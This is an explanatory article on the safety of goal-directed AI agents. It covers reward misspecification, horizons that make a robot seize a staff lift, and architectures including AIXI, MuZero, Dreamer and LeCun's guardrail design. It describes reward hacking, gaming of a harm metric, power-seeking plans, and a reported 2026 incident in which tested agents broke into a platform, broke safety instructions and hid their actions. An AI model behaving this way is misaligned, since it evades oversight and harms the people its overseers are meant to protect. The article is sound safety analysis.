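# Safety of Goal-Directed AI Systems That Grow with Compute and Data

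## The basic ideas of agents, objectives and compute

A goal-directed AI system observes its surroundings, predicts the effects of its possible actions, and chooses actions that serve a goal. These systems range from chess programs to software agents that write code, browse the web and operate other programs for hours with little supervision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly, defines an AI agent in its *Preliminary Report* as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools available to it. A plain chatbot only answers, and a person decides what to do with the answer.

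Developers have made these systems more capable largely by using more computation ("compute") and training them on more data. Whether the extra capability makes them safer or more dangerous depends on several things that are easy to confuse: what the designers asked for, what the training measured, what the system actually pursues, and how much it can do.

### The loop of observation and action

An agent works in a loop. It makes an observation, acts, and then observes the result, which informs its next action. For example, a heating controller in a house might read a thermometer and a motion sensor every hour, then switch the boiler on or off. The rule that turns these readings into switch commands is its *policy*. In a simple thermostat, the policy might be to switch the boiler on whenever the temperature is below 20 degrees. In modern AI systems, it is usually a neural network, a large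 mathematical function with many adjustable numbers.

The family wants to be comfortable without wasting gas. Comfort is hard to measure, so the engineers write down an *objective* that a machine can work with, which is to keep the hall at 20 degrees while somebody is up and burn little fuel. They train the controller with a *reward*, a number for each step that stands in for the objective. Say the controller earns 1 for every hour that the motion sensor registers somebody and the thermometer shows 20 degrees, and loses 0.3 for every hour the boiler runs. The thermometer reading is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the family cares about. A *misspecified objective* is one that fails to capture what the designers want.

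A good controller has to look past the next hour. The usual way to do so is to add up future rewards and give later ones less weight:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the coming hour, r₂ for the one after, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the time is five in the morning, the family gets up at six, and the boiler needs an hour to warm the hall and must then keep running to hold the temperature. Starting the boiler at five brings rewards of −0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 over three hours, for a discounted total of about 0.90. Starting it at six brings 0, −0.3 and 0.7, or about 0.30. A controller that counted only the first hour would leave the boiler off, because 0 beats −0.3.

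To calculate this sum in advance, the controller needs a *world model*, which predicts the temperature that each choice would lead to, and a *planner*, which compares sequences of choices. It may also have a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation. In the example, the value of a cold house at five is about 0.90 if the controller acts well from then on. With these estimates, the planner can look only a few hours ahead instead of calculating to the end of the winter.

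A trained system's *learned goal* is the goal it actually pursues, which may differ from the objective even when the reward was correct. Suppose that somebody was in the kitchen by six every morning of the training period. "Warm the hall when somebody is up" and "warm the hall by six" then earned exactly the same reward, so training could not favour the first over the second. The difference shows only when the family goes on holiday and the boiler heats an empty house.

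### Two ways of training

Current AI systems get their policies mainly from imitation learning and reinforcement learning, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe. (Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are not independent voices.)

In imitation learning, engineers collect records of what people did in various situations and adjust the network until it gives the same responses. For the heating controller, the records might cover two winters in which the family worked the switch by hand. Training a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, begins with a similar procedure on an enormous scale. The network receives the beginning of a text and predicts how it continues, and the training program adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error. The data don't show whether the continuation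 somebody wrote was a good one. Similarly, a controller that copies a forgetful family will leave the heating on when everyone is out. Bengio and colleagues fear a more serious version of this problem, in which a system that imitates people acquires their self-preservation and moral flaws along with their skills. They also think a system trained by imitation could exceed human abilities, since many copies can run in parallel and exchange information far faster than people do.

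Reinforcement learning does not need examples of anyone doing the task well. The system tries actions, and the training process returns rewards and makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. Formally, training pushes the policy towards the highest *expected* discounted sum of rewards, which is the sum above averaged over everything that might happen. Because training relies on rewards rather than examples, it can produce behaviour that no person has ever shown, such as a better heating schedule or a way to collect reward that the engineers would have forbidden had they thought of it. Trial and error in a real house would leave it cold on many nights, so engineers would probably train the controller in a simulated one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists simulation as a source of experience for modern systems, alongside interaction with the world and the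 texts, images and code that people have produced.

General-purpose systems mix these methods. According to Bengio and colleagues, these systems are trained mainly to predict how a text continues and to give answers that human raters will like. A rater's approval is again a proxy, since raters can like an answer that is false.

### Training compute, inference compute and data

*Training compute* is the computation developers use to make a system, through repeated rounds of prediction, error and adjustment. *Inference compute* is the computation the finished system uses each time it thinks or acts. Inference compute can run out quickly because the number of possible plans grows so fast. If the heating controller makes one on-or-off choice an hour, there are 8 possible schedules for the next three hours and 16,777,216 for the next day, since each further hour doubles the number. A planner with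 little inference compute has to skip nearly all of these schedules, while one with more can examine more of them and will more often find an unusual one that scores well.

Training compute and run-time compute can partly replace each other. Bengio and colleagues contrast two chess programs. One is a neural network that proposes a move immediately, using planning implicit in what it learned during training. The other searches through a tree of possible continuations before it moves, so it uses much of its compute during the game.

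On this account, learning and planning are both optimisation problems. Learning is a search for a function that scores well on a training objective, and planning is a search for a sequence of actions that scores well on a goal. Systems almost never find the perfect answer, and they rarely need a perfect plan because many plans are good enough. But more resources give better approximations. Bengio and colleagues write that larger networks, larger datasets and more inference compute have brought consistent gains in capability over the last decade. The *optimisation pressure* on an objective is how hard a system searches for behaviour that scores well on it, and added compute usually increases this pressure.

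More compute helps a system draw more out of the information it has, whereas new data can add information about the world or about what people want. If the only thermometer is in the hall, no amount of calculation will reveal that the grandmother's bedroom is freezing. A second thermometer would, and so would a record of her complaints. Whether new data help depends on what they measure. Ten more years of hall temperatures would improve the controller's predictions but still not reveal that her bedroom is cold.

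### Intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on three factors. *Intelligence* is knowledge and the ability to reason with it. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which the pursuit of a goal explains and predicts what a system does, and it is difficult to measure. *Affordances* are the actions that a system's tools, permissions and surroundings make possible.

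Goal-directedness, competence and affordances (the actions available to a system) are separate properties, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of another. A thermostat is goal-directed in a simple sense, since the aim of 20 degrees explains nearly everything it does, but it has no knowledge of houses, weather or people. A weather model trained on decades of measurements is highly competent at forecasting but doesn't steer towards any particular weather. A clean-up script with administrator rights only runs a fixed list of commands, but its affordances are enough to wipe a company's servers. A strong chess program plans deeply towards a clear goal but can only move pieces.

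Bengio and colleagues illustrate intelligence without affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. They put such a person's affordances at zero. This is slightly idealised, because many patients can still communicate by moving their eyes, and a channel to other people is already an affordance. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about an AI system in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. The system can still affect the world through the operators who read its output. Internet access greatly widens its range of affordances. They point to what human hackers have achieved, and note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

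The three factors also change at different speeds. Making a system more intelligent may take months of training and a great deal of money, but its affordances can change in a minute if someone gives it a password.

### Whether more resources improve the goal as well

More compute and data tend to improve prediction and planning, but whether they also improve a system's goal and human control over it is a separate question. Control requires both *corrigibility*, the system's disposition to let humans correct, retrain or shut it down, and *oversight*, in which people, or machines that assist them, check what the system does and why. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the problem of control at a conference reported by the Hindustan Times: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

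Suppose the family connects the heating controller to the smart plugs in the house, and one plug powers a lamp directly under the hall thermometer. Switching on the lamp raises the reading for a fraction of the cost of gas, so the controller's reward rises while the family stays cold. A controller with a crude world model does not predict this effect, but one with a better model and a longer search finds it. The extra compute improves the model and the search but not the objective, which was faulty from the start and did little harm while the controller was too weak to exploit it.

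A better world model may well predict how annoyed the family will be, but the prediction has no effect on the choice unless the objective gives weight to that annoyance. A system that predicts human judgements well is useful for building a better objective, but somebody still has to incorporate those predictions into the objective correctly.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN panel's brief of September 2026, similarly separates errors of competence from *misalignment*, in a passage that the news site Common Dreams quotes in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. When a system makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge or misreads a request, greater competence can often reduce them. When its actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning does not fix the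 failure and "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior". This claim applies to systems that already have such a goal, and leaves open how often training produces one.

Bengio and colleagues expect the risk from agents to grow with compute. They start from the premise that more dangerous plans take more computation. An AI system can escape human control only if it is good enough at skills like hacking and deception, so the probability of an escape may rise with capability. The severity rises too, because some skills, such as designing biological weapons or controlling robots, multiply the damage a system could do. This seems sound as an argument about capability, but concluding that the overall danger rises also requires that goals and controls do not improve fast enough to compensate, which is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues also propose a non-agentic system, built to explain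 and predict, which they expect to become safer as its compute grows, so they do not regard compute as dangerous in itself.

### Three conditions for loss of control

The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses *loss of control* to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In his own statement in the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to it: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". The press release is about that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents under test at OpenAI. He said that all three conditions had come together there, in a real system and outside the laboratory.

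These conditions only partly match the three factors of agency. Capability corresponds roughly to intelligence, and the environment to affordances. But goal-directedness measures only how strongly a system pursues a goal, while Bengio's first condition concerns which goal it pursues, so a strongly goal-directed system with the right goal does not meet that condition. The trick in the heating example required the faulty objective, the skill to find the lamp, and the connected plug, so the family could have prevented it by pulling out the plug.

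People who agree on the list can still disagree about which condition is to blame. In the press release, the panel gives the "default interpretation" of the Hugging Face case as neglect of basic cybersecurity, which puts the fault in the environment. If that were the full explanation, better security would be enough. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

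Bengio doubts that they would, because the conditions are not independent. A more capable system can find openings in an environment that would have contained a weaker one. At a UN Headquarters meeting covered by the Manila Times in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he pointed out that an AI system need not defeat any technical barrier if it can persuade a person to act for it. He called it "almost certain" that some systems will be smart enough to get through human defences if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved. This is his own judgement, and the brief from the panel he co-chairs does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

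## Architectures that predict and plan

The heating controller's world model, objective and planner are separate parts that an engineer could examine or replace individually. In many real systems, these parts are harder to separate. The four designs below range from a mathematical ideal, through systems that plan with a world model, to the language-model agents now in everyday use. They differ in where the prediction, objective and search are located, and therefore in what a person could find and change if the agent began to do harm.

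### One objective, two horizons

Suppose the designers of a hospital robot score it on how many parcels it delivers. Under plan A, it uses the slow goods lift and delivers 5 parcels an hour. Under plan B, it delivers nothing for the first hour while it takes over the staff lift, then delivers 8 an hour.

| Hours the planner looks ahead | Parcels under plan A | Parcels under plan B |
|---|---|---|
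| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 8 | 40 | 56 |

A planner that looks two hours ahead leaves the staff lift alone, and one that looks three hours ahead takes it. The objective is the same in both cases and doesn't mention lifts. The staff lift is worth having only because it helps with parcels, and that gain takes 2 hours and 40 minutes to make up for the lost hour, which is the solution to 5T = 8(T − 1).

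Discounting has the same effect. If the work has no fixed end and the discount factor is γ, plan A is worth 5/(1 − γ) and plan B is worth 8γ/(1 − γ). Plan B is worth more once γ exceeds 0.625. Engineers who tested the robot with a lower γ would have seen it behave well. To foresee plan B, they need to know how far ahead the agent counts its rewards, and in some designs they can't look that up.

### AIXI

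Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of an ideal agent for an environment it knows nothing about. Nobody can build AIXI, but its definition is short and shows all the parts of such an agent.

Time runs in steps up to a final step m. At each step k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept xₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Since the agent doesn't know how its environment works, it considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts. Each possible history of percepts gets a weight:

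w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = x₁…xₘ

The agent then chooses its action at the present step t:

aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{xₜ} max{aₜ₊₁} Σ{xₜ₊₁} … max{aₘ} Σ{xₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) · w

In the first line, U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program q takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, so each program is a possible model of the world. A program counts only if it reproduces everything the agent has experienced so far and then produces the particular future being considered. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 13-bit program has weight 1/8,192. Simpler explanations therefore get more weight, which is a version of Occam's razor.

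The second line is easiest to read from right to left. The bracket holds the total reward from now to the end in one possible future, and w is the weight of that future. Each Σ sums over the percepts the environment might return at a step, and each max takes the value of the agent's best action at that step. The braces show what each operation ranges over. The argmax at the front returns the action that leads to the highest weighted total. So w is the prediction, the sum of rewards is the objective, and the alternating max and Σ are the search. Once AIXI has learned from its percepts how lifts work, it chooses plan A if m is two hours and plan B if m is three hours.

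AIXI cannot be computed because w is a sum over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing the next percept. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is merely slow. A computer can raise its estimate of w by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how far the estimate is from the true value. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a length l and runs each for at most t steps. It still takes on the order of t · 2^l steps for every decision, and 2^l is about 10^30 when l is only 100 bits. A cruder approximation, which samples possible futures and allows only a narrow class of environments, has learned to play a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

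AIXI has weaknesses even as a theoretical ideal. Hutter proved it optimal in several senses, but he and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that every policy satisfies one of these definitions of optimality and that another depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI is also defined as separate from its environment, so it cannot represent the possibility of being damaged or rewritten.

In theory, a person could change AIXI's horizon by changing m, or its objective by changing the source of its rewards. Its world model would be much harder to inspect, because it is a mixture of infinitely many programs, none of which needs to have a part that corresponds to "lift" or "staff". AIXI also receives its rewards as numbers within the percept, and it maximises those numbers whether they come from delivered parcels or from a tampered counter.

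### MuZero and Dreamer

Practical systems replace AIXI's endless list of programs with a single learned world model, and its complete search with a selective one. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games this way. Its predecessor AlphaZero used the rules of the game as its world model, but MuZero planned without them and had to learn what its moves would lead to.

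MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns the current observation into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the next internal state and the reward. The third estimates the value of an internal state and suggests which actions look promising there. To choose a move, the program starts from the present state and follows promising actions through predicted states until it reaches one it has not yet examined. It estimates that state's value, uses the estimate to update its values for the actions along the path, and repeats the search from the present state. After many passes, it plays the move the search favoured.

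In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe the same division of labour in MuZero's predecessors. One component proposes moves and another evaluates them, so the program can prune a search tree that would otherwise grow exponentially. The game's outcome later shows whether the value function rated a position too high or too low, and training corrects the error.

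A value function can extend a planner's horizon beyond its search depth. Suppose the parcel robot's planner searches only two hours ahead. On parcels alone, it would choose plan A, by 10 to 8. But it also adds the estimated value of the situation at the end of the search, which is higher if the robot controls the staff lift. If the value function covers just one further hour, the totals are 10 + 5 = 15 for plan A and 8 + 8 = 16 for plan B, so the planner chooses plan B. An engineer who checked only the search depth would wrongly expect it to choose plan A.

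Dreamer, a line of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, does most of its searching during training. It learns a world model from experience, then uses that model to train a policy network. The policy acts in imagined situations, the world model predicts what follows, and training makes actions that led to high predicted reward more likely. In the real environment, the policy chooses actions directly, without a planner to compare alternatives. Dreamer 4, the most recent major version, appeared in 2025. It learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, trained inside its world model, and could then obtain diamonds, a task that takes many steps, without having practised in the game itself.

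In both MuZero and Dreamer, engineers write the reward function used in training and can read and change it. Changing it doesn't affect a finished agent until someone retrains the agent's learned parts, which still reflect the old rewards. People can examine MuZero's search tree, but the states in it are lists of numbers that need not resemble a chessboard, because training only requires them to be useful for predicting rewards, values and moves. Dreamer's world model can turn its predictions into images that people can inspect, but there is no search tree to show why the trained policy took a particular action.

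People can also test a world model from outside. *YAM World Model*, a small project in the style of Dreamer 4, predicts video of a robot arm from commands to its joints. Its developer warns that a model trained on one repetitive scene can learn to ignore the commands and continue the video from the pixels alone. To check for this, people can run the same clip with the true commands, with shuffled ones and with none, and see whether the predicted videos differ. This check is sensible for any planner, because a model that ignores actions would predict the same future for every plan.

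### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun wants to build AI systems from separate parts and make safety one of them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions. A cost module scores states with a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

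The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired, so training cannot alter it. It is analogous to pain, hunger or pleasure, and the agent always acts to keep it low in the long run. The *critic* is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. It acts as a value function with the sign reversed, since the agent minimises cost instead of maximising reward.

To plan, the actor proposes actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores those states. Because every module is differentiable (one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output), the actor can calculate how to adjust each action to lower the predicted cost. It repeats this until the plan stops improving, carries out the first action or the first few, and plans again from the new situation. Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control,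 to control machines for decades.

For long tasks, LeCun stacks planners in levels. His lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), use the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level plans in terms of distance to Paris, and its predicted states become subtasks for the level below. One subtask is getting to the airport, which requires going down to the street and taking a taxi. Because the world is not fully predictable, the world model can produce several possible outcomes for one plan, and the planner can prepare for the average or worst case.

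The slides also contain his safety claim. The planner minimises a task cost, which measures the distance from the goal, plus *guardrail* costs, which no training can change and which apply to every state along the predicted path:

total cost = task(sₙ) + guard(s₁) + guard(s₂) + … + guard(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the predicted states. LeCun concludes that such a system is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The contrast is with language models, which developers make safer through further training on examples. As he tells Manyika, such training never covers the endless tail of unusual requests. A guardrail cost works differently because the agent computes it afresh for each plan it considers, including plans for situations that nobody foresaw. AMI Labs, the company that he now chairs, likewise promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails". It has raised over a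 billion dollars, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

Suppose the parcel robot's designers add a guardrail that subtracts 5 parcels from a plan's score, once, for taking over the staff lift. Plan A is then better at three hours, by 15 to 11, but plan B still leads by 51 to 40 over an eight-hour shift. The penalty only moves the break-even point from 2 hours 40 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes. If the designers instead subtract 4 parcels for every hour in which staff cannot use the lift, plan B gains at most 4 an hour and never overtakes plan A. LeCun's guardrails cover the whole path, so they can take this second form. But they are still terms in a sum, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh them unless the designers set the penalty high enough or reject plans that violate the guardrails altogether.

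A guardrail also has to detect the harm it is meant to prevent. LeCun's preferred kind of world model is designed to predict an abstract summary of the future. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that a driver needs to anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf, and that the system may drop whatever is hard to predict. This makes planning feasible, but people are hard to predict too. If the summary leaves out the nurse waiting by the lift, no cost function computed from the summary can take her into account.

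### The dispute over the cost module

Steven Byrnes, who specialises in the safety of such agents, accepts most of LeCun's architecture. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he expects engineers to build an agent with a world model, a value function, a planner and a "reward function calculator", and he names MuZero as a forerunner. He objects to LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests that this cost could be low when the agent interacts with people or perceives joy in those nearby, and high when it wields dangerous tools. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to turn such phrases into a cost function that would reliably make a capable agent kind or controllable, and that LeCun's paper gives the problem only a few sentences.

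Byrnes tries to fill the gap himself. Engineers might pay people to label video frames for whether anyone in view is happy, in pain or praising the robot, then train a network on the labels, freeze it, and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. An agent would then score very well if it strapped people into beds and kept them on a heroin drip so that they deliriously thanked it. Byrnes doesn't say the agent would certainly do this, but he guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely, and he sees no strong reason to expect otherwise.

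The trouble is that both networks must extrapolate. The frozen network must evaluate scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Both will make mistakes. In ordinary use these might be rare and fall in either direction, but a planner selects the plans with the lowest predicted cost, so it favours plans whose cost the networks underestimate. The critic can also learn to predict something other than the intended cost, a problem Byrnes discusses at length for value functions in general.

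The parcel robot could have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the guardrail detects blocked staff by counting the minutes someone waits at the lift after pressing the call button. The robot could hang an "out of order" sign on the door. Staff would then take the stairs without pressing the button, and the measured harm would fall to zero even though they still couldn't use the lift. Making the guardrail immutable prevents it from drifting during training, but also preserves this mistake. People could intervene to some extent through the configurator, which can adjust the balance between costs, but Meta AI lists how to build and train the configurator among the open questions.

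Byrnes regards the cost function as an unsolved but not impossible problem, because human brains already contain some mechanism that makes most people care about others. He worries about the division of labour. He expects engineers to keep improving world models and planners while putting very simple things into the reward calculator, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, because far fewer people work on that part. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might meet Byrnes's objections.

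LeCun's confidence seems to rest on a different view of how to make AI safe. A commenter in an online discussion of his paper, who had read an earlier debate between LeCun and Stuart Russell, thought he was relying on safeguards that let people recover when a system behaves badly, rather than on a cost function that is right from the start. Byrnes's objection is much weaker if engineers notice the sign on the lift door in the first week and rewrite the guardrail, but it remains strong if the failures appear only once the agent can find plans that its engineers would not recognise or could not undo.

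There is little evidence on either side. LeCun calls his 2022 paper a statement of vision rather than a technical paper in the usual sense. In 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from video and can guide a robot arm in unfamiliar surroundings. Its planner minimises the distance to a picture of the desired result, so it tests LeCun's ideas about prediction and planning but barely tests the guardrails.

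### Whether explicit plans are easier to inspect

*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) argues that people might have a chance to stop an agent with a faulty cost function if it writes out its plan before acting. In LeCun's design, the agent takes an action because its world model predicted that the action would lead to a low-cost state. If people can interpret the predicted states, they can check a plan for disasters before the agent carries it out. For the parcel robot, they would look for any predicted state in which the robot controls the staff lift. This is easier than deducing the plan from the activity of a policy network, where predictions aren't clearly distinguished from preferences.

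One of Vendrov's conditions is that somebody first works out what the numbers inside the world model represent, which he thinks is feasible. Commenters on his post were less sure, and one pointed out that the world model would still be a large set of learned numbers. Another condition is that each module does only the job its label describes. If engineers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator might develop its own habits of action, and the visible plan would then explain less of the system's behaviour. A powerful enough agent could also learn to model the check and plan around it.

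Planning is slow, so LeCun's design allows engineers to train a fast policy network to imitate the planner's results. An agent that acts from a policy network, as Dreamer does, produces no plan for people to inspect.

A checker that can read a plan still needs to know what to look for in it. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, an article from the University of York, points out that world models are built to predict, and that safety limits and operating assumptions are usually not part of them. A self-driving car's model may have learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions. To trust the car, engineers also need to know how its safety changes as visibility falls or a sensor degrades, and whether the conditions under which they tested it still hold. Likewise, a checker could see a correct prediction that the robot will be holding the staff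 lift at ten o'clock and not know that an emergency team needs the lift then.

For these reasons, Vendrov expects the safety of such systems to depend heavily on how much power deployers give the agent, how carefully they check its plans, and how long they let it plan. An operator might, for example, move the parcel robot from two hours to three without considering lifts. He compares the work to making self-driving cars safe, where engineers understand the individual components well but need huge amounts of testing to learn how they behave together. He also warns that each further step in reliability may cost ten times as much as the last.

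### Language-model agents

Developers build today's most widely used agents around a language model instead of following any of these blueprints. The model first learns to predict text, then learns through reinforcement learning to give answers that people rate highly. LeCun notes that when the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can rate it instead by checking whether it works. More recent training also rewards whole sequences of actions, such as a long session of fixing software.

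Developers turn the network into an agent by running it in a loop. An ordinary program gives the network a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The network writes a continuation, which may include reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command or opens a web page. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the network again. The loop ends when the network writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

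This system has no separate component that specifies its goal. The reward function was used during training, but the finished agent doesn't use it. The user's request is only one piece of text in the agent's input, and no module scores plans against it. The network's response to the request depends on billions of parameters set in training, and nobody can identify which ones encode the agent's goal. Dreamer's finished policy also lacks a separate goal component, but its engineers know which single reward shaped it, whereas a language-model agent has learned from the writing of millions of people and then from many kinds of reward.

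Prediction has no fixed place in the loop either. The network can often describe what would happen if a robot blocked a hospital lift, but nothing makes it work this out before it acts. In the lecture that Brown University reported in April 2026, LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called potentially dangerous. He is right that they lack a separate component for prediction, but they may still be able to predict. A theorem about general agents implies that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model somewhere in its network.

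LeCun also argues that such systems can never be reliable. In his 2024 slides, he reasons that if each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, that probability is about 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.7 per cent for 5,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier one. The second assumption often fails in an agent loop, because the agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. The slides also list tool use among the things language models are bad at, but that judgement is out of date, because agents now write and test software for hours.

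The search happens in several places. Reinforcement learning searches for good behaviour during training. When the agent runs, it may compare options in its written reasoning or try actions and observe the results. Some systems generate many candidate answers and have a separate network pick the best. LeCun calls this a very primitive form of search and says that a pure language model does no search at all.

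If a language model controlled the parcel robot, there would be no horizon setting to read. Whether it favoured plan A or plan B would depend partly on its training. If developers had rewarded it for parcels delivered in simulated two-hour shifts, taking over a lift would have earned it less than using the slow one, and training would have discouraged the habit. In eight-hour shifts, the same reward would have encouraged it. The trained model might keep the habit in jobs of any length, and its instructions would be the same whichever shift length was used in training.

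People can still read the instructions, the tool requests and their results, and usually the written reasoning, although the network can act on considerations that it never writes down. They can also change the instructions within seconds, but an instruction to leave the staff lift alone works only as far as training has made the network follow instructions. Retraining changes the network's behaviour but does not show what it has learned instead. The program around the network gives firmer control, because every tool request passes through it. If that program has no command for the staff lift, the robot cannot call the lift, whatever it has learned, unless it finds another way to the button or persuades somebody to press it.

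## How accurate an agent's world model must be

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that broadly competent agents must have learned a predictive model of the world. It also proves a limit on how wrong that model can be. The result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it directly.

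### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem describes an agent's competence with two numbers. The first, the *goal depth* n, is the largest number of sequential sub-goals the agent can handle. For the hospital robot, "collect the parcel, then call the lift, then ride to the ward" has depth 3. A goal can also offer alternatives. Completing any one of them is enough, and the longest sets the goal's depth.

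An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could reach. For example, if the best possible robot would deliver a parcel on 80 per cent of attempts, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must deliver it on at least 72 per cent.

A world model here is a list of probabilities. Each entry P is the probability that a particular action, taken in a particular state, leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

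|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that pressing the call button brings the lift within a minute half the time, so P is 0.5, and that δ is 0.1. At depth 101 the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. At depth 10,001 it is at most about 0.0075, so goals a hundred times as deep require a model ten times as accurate. The bound also applies to agents that often fail. With a δ of 0.9, for example, the error at depth 10,001 is at most about 0.022.

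The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the lift sticks between floors once in a thousand rides, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of sticking. A robot could be this competent with a world model in which lifts never stick. The bound falls below one in a thousand only at depths above roughly 2,200. Richens and colleagues accept that agents of limited depth need not learn such transitions. This matters for safety because many serious accidents are rare.

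### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot has two lamps and can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can flash the left lamp and then call the lift 10 times, succeeding if the lift arrives within a minute on at most 2 calls. Or it can flash the right lamp and make the same 10 calls, succeeding if the lift arrives within a minute on more than 2. The robot can't affect how often the lift arrives that quickly, so its best choice is the lamp that goes with the more probable outcome.

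If the true probability that a lift arrives promptly is 0.3, the probability of at most 2 prompt arrivals in ten calls is 0.38 and the probability of more than 2 is 0.62, so a good agent flashes the right lamp to choose "more than 2". With a limit of 3, the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.35, so it flashes the left lamp. An observer who raises the limit one call at a time sees the agent switch lamps at 3 and infers that the probability is near 3 in 10. The first flash shows the agent's choice, so the observer doesn't have to look inside the network or wait for any lift. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

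An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong limit. With a δ of 0.4, the robot may choose wrongly at a limit of 2, because 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of 0.62. At limits of 1 and 3 the gap is too wide for this mistake, so the switch comes at either 2 or 3. More calls make the estimate more precise. Each call uses two sub-goals, one for making it and one for its outcome, and the lamp adds one more, so a depth of 101 allows 50 calls. For small δ and large n, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n, which is faster than the general bound.

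The conclusion fails for agents that look only one step ahead. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal at every goal it must reach immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. If two call buttons work equally often, pressing either one is optimal, whether they always work or never do. The agent's choice therefore puts no limit on P. A one-step agent may still have a world model, but its success is not evidence that it does.

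### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, and then used a simplified version of the method to recover a model from each agent's choices. For goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 after 500 steps to 0.034 after 10,000.

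Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, and the average error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work. But increasing the depth soon stopped helping. For the agents with the most experience, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600, presumably because the procedure can recover only what an agent has learned, however deep the goals are.

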